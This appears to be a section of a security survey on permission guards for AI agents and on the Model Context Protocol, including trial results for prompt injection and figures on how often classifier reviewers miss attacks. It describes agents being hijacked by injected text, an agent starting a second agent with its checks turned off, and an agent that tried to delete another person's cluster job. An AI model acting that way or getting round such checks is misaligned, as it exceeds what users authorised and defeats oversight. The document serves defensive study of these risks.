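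The proofs also cover changes to a policy, which can have surprising effects when permissions have limited uses. Suppose a task has to delete files A and B, and its policy permits one deletion of B and then, further down the list, one deletion of A. Someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B. It could, however, delete A twice, which the original policy didn't allow.

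Agenra can certify that a policy change keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls working. On 51 test revisions, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote those revisions themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real changes would qualify. A certificate also doesn't show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the limit on Alice's report from one message to two keeps every earlier sequence working, but it also allows a second message.

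In trials with two language models, the researchers compared Agenra with a guard they had written by hand for the task. With no attack, both models completed all five deliveries in every set-up. Under a fixed set of attacks, the results were:

| Model | Guard | Unauthorised sends | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen | Handwritten | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen | Agenra | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
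| Hermes | None | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Hermes | Handwritten | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Hermes | Agenra | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The guards stopped the leaks without reducing task completion further. The attacks themselves diverted the agents from their tasks, and blocking a bad call did not bring them back. Agenra did no better than the handwritten guard here, so its advantages are its proofs and easier maintenance. These trials predate the origin rule. In similar trials with three Claude configurations, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show a benefit from guards.

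### Authority passed to sub-agents

An agent that starts a sub-agent has to give it some authority, and the simplest way is to copy the parent's. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, sub-agents inherit the parent's permission mode if it is `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions`. A sub-agent that only needs to search the web may then also have permission to edit files.

Delegation can also hide where an instruction came from. Inside the sub-agent, the parent's instruction appears where the user's message would, so a task that the parent invented looks like one the user requested. Claude Code's auto mode therefore has the classifier review the task before the sub-agent starts, while the context still shows what the user asked for. The classifier also reviews each action as it happens and all of the work at the end, in case a web page hijacked the sub-agent during the run.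 If the final review finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a warning attached. Whether the parent then acts on the report depends partly on the model.

Rules about earlier actions also have to account for sub-agents. In the issue-tracker example, one sub-agent could read the private code and pass a summary to another that posts it. A rule that checks only the second sub-agent's history would allow the post, because that sub-agent never opened the repository. The harness has to keep one history for all sub-agents or attach labels that travel with the data. Agenra can follow labelled values between calls and set a sensitivity limit for each agent, but its proofs assume one call at a time, and sub-agents often run in parallel.

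An agent with shell access can also get around the limits by starting a second coding agent with all checks turned off. Claude Code's classifier blocks this by default. Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration at OpenAI that always allowed it.

### What people catch at a permission prompt

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it earlier reported 93%. The company suggests that many users click through without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. In internal use at OpenAI, a second model that reviews requests approved 99.1% of those it received.

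A study that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had rejected.

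The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't hurt them, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic used the study to justify a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, these limitations can't easily explain such a large difference, and the decline over a session fits ordinary habituation.

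Even an attentive user may approve a dangerous command, because the prompt usually shows the command while its danger may depend on facts that are not on the screen. A user can't tell from `python fix.py` what the script does. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not colleagues depend on it, and a recipient's address looks the same whether it came from the user's contacts or a malicious page.

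Claude Code users do reject other prompts, including 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Users can compare a plan with what they intended more easily than they can a shell command, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. Reviewing a plan also can't replace checks on individual calls, because the agent may do something the plan didn't mention.

### A second model as reviewer

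A second model can review calls without getting tired, and its designers can choose what input it receives. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad call. It also withholds tool results so that text from a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

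In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier worked in two stages, a quick check that erred towards blocking and a slower review of whatever the quick check had flagged:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review spared users much friction but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, but they were real cases in which an agent had done more than an employee wanted. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

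OpenAI's reviewer shows a similar pattern. In OpenAI's illustration of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer blocked seven of them, and in four cases the agent found a safer way to continue. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections aimed at destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate for injections fell to 90.2%, though they consider many of the missed cases minor. Attackers also misled the reviewer into approving commands in the team's own tests, and the team does not expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

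For a direct comparison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the test is weak evidence of the classifier's contribution. A reviewer's effect was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks did not adapt to either reviewer, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

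### From approval to effect

The action that runs can differ from the one that was approved. One defence is to bind the approval to a canonical action, a single exact form of the call. SecureClaw does this with its keyed fingerprint. Agenra's canonical action records the tool, the argument values and the identity of each stored value. Agenra accepts each approval only once and marks it as used before the tool starts.

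If the user approves a summary for Alice and the agent then edits the summary, Agenra rejects the call. It also rejects a newly generated summary with identical wording, because the user approved a particular stored value. Approval doesn't override other rules, so a user who mistakenly approves the full private report still can't send it to a destination that accepts only Public data.

Strict binding requires a new approval for every retry after a network error and for any small correction, and more prompts make people less attentive.

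Binding also doesn't prevent changes outside the command. After a user approves the upload of `notes.txt`, another program may rewrite the file before the upload begins, leaving the approved command unchanged. Agenra avoids this by sending the stored copy, but most shell commands read whatever the file contains when they run.

The harness can therefore check authority again when a call is about to take effect. If an add-on script changes a call after the classifier has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call. It also runs `git status` before commands that would discard uncommitted work, so that the classifier's input shows what would be lost. Sandboxes check even later, because the operating system examines each write as it happens. Commands that the user approves to run outside the sandbox lose that protection, and they are often the ones that most need it.

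Even a late check can leave a gap. Codex looks up a host's network address before it allows a connection and blocks private addresses. OpenAI says this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, in which the address changes after the check. It says a complete fix would have to force the connection to use the checked address.

### The permissions nobody can list in advance

Security engineers try to give each program only the authority it needs, a principle known as least privilege. Someone can write down the authority an agent needs to send a report to Alice. But when the task is to "get the failing tests to pass", nobody knows at the start which files the agent must change, which packages it must install or which websites it must consult, because finding that out is part of the task.

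Users can grant broad access and accept the risk, or grant access step by step and answer prompts that people stop reading. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that harnesses could grant each permission when a task requires it and revoke it right after. It lists this as an open research question and warns that it would make recurring tasks, such as a daily calendar update, less convenient. This approach also needs a way to determine when a task requires a permission, and a hijacked agent can request permissions too.

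Permissions with a limited number of uses create a further difficulty. Suppose a task has two single-use permissions, one covering call A or call B and the other covering call A or call C. If the agent starts with A, the guard has to use up one of the permissions, which rules out B if it picks the first and C if it picks the second. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove, following an earlier result by Barth and Mitchell, that no fixed rule can always choose correctly without knowing the later calls.

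A model could generate the policy from the user's request, so the user wouldn't have to write rules. Like CaMeL's plan, the policy is safe from injected text if the model writes it before the agent reads any. But if the model misunderstands the request, the guard will enforce the wrong policy throughout the task.

Claude Code's classifier gives some idea of how such errors arise, because it also has to infer what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

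Clearer requests would help, but users often don't know which details matter. In another incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A policy that let the agent delete only one job would not have prevented this unless it specified the job's identifier, which the user had not given.

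## What the protocol requires and what software enforces

Even a good permission policy depends on software that other people wrote. After a guard approves a call to an MCP server, the server still has to check who sent it, and the client has to send the user's login details to the right place. The MCP specification sets out these duties, but its rules take effect only when developers build them into clients, servers or the SDKs used to write them.

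### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The specification follows a convention for internet standards in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. A program that violates a MUST can often still exchange messages with programs that comply.

In the Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026, servers MUST validate the tool inputs they receive, clients SHOULD show those inputs to the user before sending them, and a server MAY offer different tools to callers with different permissions. A person SHOULD also always be able to deny a call. Because this is only a recommendation, a harness can run calls without asking the user, as Claude Code does in auto mode, and still comply.

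The table lists the revision's main security duties, including the login rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. An authorisation server is the login service that issues credentials, and its issuer is the web address that identifies it. The last column assumes a tester who can connect a test client or server but can't read the other side's code.

| Duty | Who bears it | Mandatory? | Can an outsider test it? |
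|---|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Server | Yes | Partly, by sending malformed calls |
| Control access to tools | Server | Yes | Partly, by trying to reach one account's data from another |
| Limit the rate of calls | Server | Yes | Yes, by sending many calls |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Server | Yes | Hardly, without a definition of a clean output |
| Reject requests whose headers and body disagree | Server | Yes | Yes, with one mismatched request |
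| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | Yes | Partly, since the client decides which servers it trusts |
| Ask before sensitive operations | Client | No | Yes, by using the client |
| Check structured results against the output schema | Client | No | Yes, by returning an invalid result |
| Name the issuer in login responses | Authorisation server | No | Yes, by logging in |
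| Check the issuer's name if the response includes it | Client | Yes | Yes, with a test login service |
| Use each credential only with the service that issued it | Client | Yes | Partly, because a client can reach a login service by several routes |
| Not fetch outside references in schemas automatically | Client and server | Yes | Yes, with a reference to a test address |
| Limit schema depth and validation time | Client and server | No | Partly, by timing large schemas |

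Login requirements are relatively easy to test because they concern exact values. The requirements closest to prompt injection are mandatory but harder to test. A server that passes on a deceptive email word for word may have worked correctly, and no simple test can determine whether it should have removed something.

### Why richer schemas are harder to check

Since the July 2026 revision, tools can use every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, including references, which let an author define something once and use it in several places:

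```json
"properties": {
  "home": { "$ref": "#/$defs/address" },
  "work": { "$ref": "#/$defs/address" }
}
```

These two references point to a definition elsewhere in the same schema, but a reference can also be a web address. A validator that follows it sends a request from the user's network to an address the server's owner chose. The document at that address could also change while the hash of the approved schema stays the same. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids programs from fetching outside references automatically.

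According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*, some versions of the official Python kit fetched external references in a tool's output schema. A server could use such a reference to make the client request a web address or read a local file while checking the tool's results. The flaw affected only clients that checked results, which the specification recommends.

A schema can also take too long to check. If each of 20 levels offers three alternatives, a validator that tries every path makes 3²⁰ checks at the lowest level, or about 3.5 billion. Such a schema can still be short, because all three alternatives can reference the same next level. The maintainers recommend limits on schema depth and validation time. If a check exceeds a limit, the safe rule is for the harness to reject the call.

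Alternatives make default values harder to handle too. Suppose the customer tool accepts a name or a city, with a different default limit for each:

```json
"anyOf": [
  {
    "required": ["name"],
    "properties": { "limit": { "default": 10 } }
  },
  {
    "required": ["city"],
    "properties": { "limit": { "default": 1000 } }
  }
]
```

A call with both a name and a city but no limit matches both alternatives, so it is valid, but the schema does not determine which default limit applies. A guard could fill in 10 and approve the call, while the executor fills in 1,000. The shared parse is the strongest defence against such disagreements, but it does not follow `anyOf`.

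MCP also has its own schema keyword, `x-mcp-header`, which copies an argument into a header of the web request so that gateways and other intermediaries can read it without opening the body. The server's author chooses which arguments to copy and SHOULD NOT include passwords, keys or personal data. Since that is only a recommendation, a careful client needs to check for itself which arguments it is about to expose.

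### Requests without sessions

Under the previous revision, a client could open a session with a remote server and receive a session ID to send with every later request. The July 2026 revision removes these sessions. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. This makes large services easier to run, but Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the change also moves security work from the protocol to developers.

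For example, if the server has logins, the protocol's guidance treats the shopping-basket identifier as a name and recommends checking on every call that the caller may use that basket. Without this check, the login adds no protection for the basket, and an attacker might obtain the identifier through prompt injection. This guidance is not binding, though servers have a general duty to control access.

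Developers also have to protect state that passes through the client. When a server interrupts a call to ask the user a question, it may give the client a record of its progress, which the client returns with the answer. In an example from the maintainers, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the record is Base64 text that decodes to a list of three file names. A server that acts on the returned list must make sure nobody has changed it, for instance by signing it.

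Two other changes need similar care:

- **Long-running tasks:** the maintainers removed the request that listed tasks because they could not restrict it safely without sessions. A server still has to check who owns a task before it reports on the task or changes it.
- **Cached tool lists:** a server labels each list public or private, which determines whether a shared cache may reuse it for other users. If the list depends on the user's permissions, a wrong label could show one user's tools to another.

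Sessions did not guarantee these checks either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python kit, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity. The kit accepted requests from anyone who had a session's ID, even if their login token belonged to someone other than the session's owner. A single update to the kit could fix every server that installed it, whereas mistakes in identifier checks that developers write themselves have to be fixed one at a time.

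The revision also prohibits a server from questioning the user unless it is handling a request from the client, so every question relates to something the user or agent started.

### Tool annotations

The specification defines four main annotations for a tool's behaviour. If one is missing, the default assumes the worst:

| Annotation | What the server claims when it is true | Default if missing |
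|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

These claims are useful for display, such as showing a warning next to a destructive tool or listing read-only tools separately. They are an unsafe basis for granting permission because they come from the server that the permission should restrict. If a client runs tools labelled read-only without asking the user, a malicious server can avoid the prompt by giving its deletion tool that label.

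An accurate "read-only" label can also mislead, because it describes what a tool changes but not what information it sends out. A tool that opens web pages may change nothing, but an agent could leak a secret by putting it in the address it opens.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what annotations were for if clients couldn't trust them. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post published by Model Context Protocol (2026), Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) set out what annotations can and cannot do and cite five separate proposals for new ones. They suggest that a client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before it runs a destructive one.

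New annotations could also show which tools read private data, receive untrusted content or send data out, so that a client could detect when one session combines all three. This is the strongest argument for keeping annotations, but the client would still have to verify the labels.

The maintainers' argument holds for servers the user already has good reason to trust. For other servers, a client can let annotations add checks but never remove them. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, asking the user for approval is sensible even if the annotation is false. If the server marks the tool as harmless, the client should treat the annotation as missing.

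### A credential sent to the wrong login service

The September 2026 flaw in the official Python kit shows how software can leave a gap in a rule that looks clear on paper. It concerned OAuth, a widely used system that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. A typical login has four steps:

1. The client asks the MCP server which authorisation server handles its logins.
2. The client looks up that service's login details, including the address to which it must send credentials.
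3. The user signs in, and the service returns a one-time code.
4. The client sends the code, a one-time proof key and often a long-lived client secret to the address from step 2, and receives an access token.

The MCP server controls the answer in the first step, so a client that already has credentials for a real service needs its own record of where they belong. The July revision requires clients to store credentials under the issuer's name, never use them with another authorisation server, and register again if the authorisation server changes.

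Affected versions of the SDK did not always check the answer. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), citing the maintainers' advisory, reports that a malicious MCP server could obtain the client secret, authorization code and proof key, then use them to request a token from the real service. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, demonstrated the full exchange. It says that users see the genuine login page when they sign in, so being careful would not protect them.

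| Release line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The severity is 7.5 out of 10 for the two kinds of login that run without a person and 6.5 for the interactive kind. The flaw affected remote connections in which the kit handled the login. It did not affect MCP servers built with the kit, local connections or clients that attach their own tokens.

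The July revision also requires a client to compare the issuer named in a login response's `iss` field, if present, with its own record before it uses the code. This rule would not have been enough by itself, because logins between machines have no such response, and in interactive logins the response can name the right issuer while the client still has the wrong address for sending credentials. The client must therefore also check the login details, whichever route they arrive by. The November 2025 revision alone listed up to three addresses where a client had to look for these details, according to Model Context Protocol (2025).

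The fixed versions determine which login service (the "issuer") to expect before they fetch its details, and they reject details that name a different one. But for the two kinds of machine login that the kit still supports, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing" until the developer also supplies the issuer's name. The developer gave the kit these credentials in advance, so the kit may have no other record of where they belong. Version 1.30.0 of the kit gives a warning about this, but Python hides it by default. Developers also have to clear old stored registrations, which are not tied to an issuer.

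By spring 2026, Billieres had already reported that the Python and TypeScript kits did not validate the issuer, but Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of a known issue. On 31 July, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* noted that this version still lacked the check. The fixes followed on 7 September.

A related flaw could send a key to the wrong host without any login. According to GitLab's list of advisories, some versions of the same kit followed redirects to other sites and sent along custom headers, which might contain an API key. The tests of Corvic's credential broker did not cover this redirect risk.

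### Who is responsible for a start-up command

An MCP client starts a server on the user's machine by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security claimed that this design was a systemic vulnerability because the official kits ran any command they received. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the command ran even if no working MCP server started.

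OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let its users enter the start-up command. On a shared or public installation, a stranger could run commands on someone else's computer. OX says it ran commands on six companies' live services and made more than 30 reports to developers, which led to ten entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. The headline figure of 200,000 exposed servers was an estimate. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* puts the number that OX confirmed as vulnerable at 7,374.

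Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". TechRadar's *Experts flag potentially critical security issues at heart of Anthropic MCP* reports that the company called the behaviour "expected". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and made developers responsible for securing their code. OX answered that tens of thousands of developers could not each be expected to find and fix a risk built into kits they trust.

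On a personal computer, Anthropic's position is reasonable. The setting exists to start a program, and the computer's owner could run the same command without MCP. The position is much weaker for a hosted product, where the person who enters the command doesn't own the machine and the product becomes a confused deputy. The kit can't determine who wrote the command, so the product's developer has to control who may set it.

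OX's position implies that the kit should be safe by default, so that one change protects everyone who uses it. That would help developers who never considered the risk, but the change is hard to design. Flowise, a tool for building agents, filtered the commands but remained vulnerable. Permission rules for shell commands fail the same way, and a filter in the official kit could too. Requiring developers to list exact commands in advance would be stronger but would make new servers harder to install.

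Permission also has limits on a personal computer, because an approved command may not run the same code every time. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that James Lagermann examined at Corelight, a network security company. Its configuration named one fixed release and never changed, but the launcher fixed only the server's version, not the versions of its dependencies (the other packages it needs). Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed versions.

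Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the installation instructions for 23 of them would download dependencies again at each launch, installation or build. Frequent downloads make a user more likely to receive a malicious package, even if it is available for only a few minutes or hours. The sample came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so it doesn't show how common such instructions are elsewhere.

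Corelight then froze five servers by recording a hash for every package and starting the installed copy directly. Across 457 starts in two weeks, each server's package list matched the one recorded at installation. However, frozen packages do not receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone has to check the packages for vulnerabilities and approve updates, and most people who click "allow" on a start-up command are unlikely to do this.

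### Conformance tests and official guidance

MCP's maintainers keep a conformance suite, a set of test scenarios that they run against the official kits. The results count towards each kit's tier, a rating of its support and maintenance. Under a rule introduced with the July revision, a proposal for the main specification cannot become final until the suite contains a matching scenario. The suite tests how software behaves, so it can catch a kit whose documentation is correct but whose code is not.

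A scenario covers only the situations its author anticipated. The Python kit was in the top tier while it had the credential flaw. A test with one legitimate login service would not reveal what a client does when a server gives it the wrong login service. Passing the suite also doesn't show how a company has configured its own server, whether it has installed the latest kit or what code it has added.

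Other guidance is only advisory. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has an MCP Top 10 list of risks for developers to consider. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published guidance that, as Kale reports, warned that MCP's adoption had outpaced its security model. Such documents can lead a company to fund repairs, and a buyer can write them into a contract. But a company can claim to follow them without anyone having tested its software.

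### What users cannot verify

A user who connects to a remote server can't tell whether it follows the specification. The server reports its own name and protocol version, and the owner of an outdated or malicious server can set these to anything. Tests show how the server responds to the tester, but not how it treats other customers or what it does with their data.

Servers have the same problem with clients. When a server asks whether to delete three files, the client's answer doesn't prove that a person saw the question. A client that always answers "yes" looks the same to the server as one whose user always agrees. The server can limit what each account may do, but it can't enforce the recommendation to keep a person in control.

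Compatibility with older software weakens the rules further. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. The protocol's July revision deprecates an older method of registering clients but keeps it available for authorisation servers that don't support the replacement. The new deprecation policy keeps features for at least twelve months before removal. This gives companies time to upgrade, but clients that support the older methods have to secure them too.

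The issuer check has a similar exception. Clients must check the issuer's name if it is present, but authorisation servers are only advised to send it. A server that omits the name therefore avoids the check. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject responses without the name. A cautious client could reject them now, but its users would lose access to every service that doesn't yet send it.
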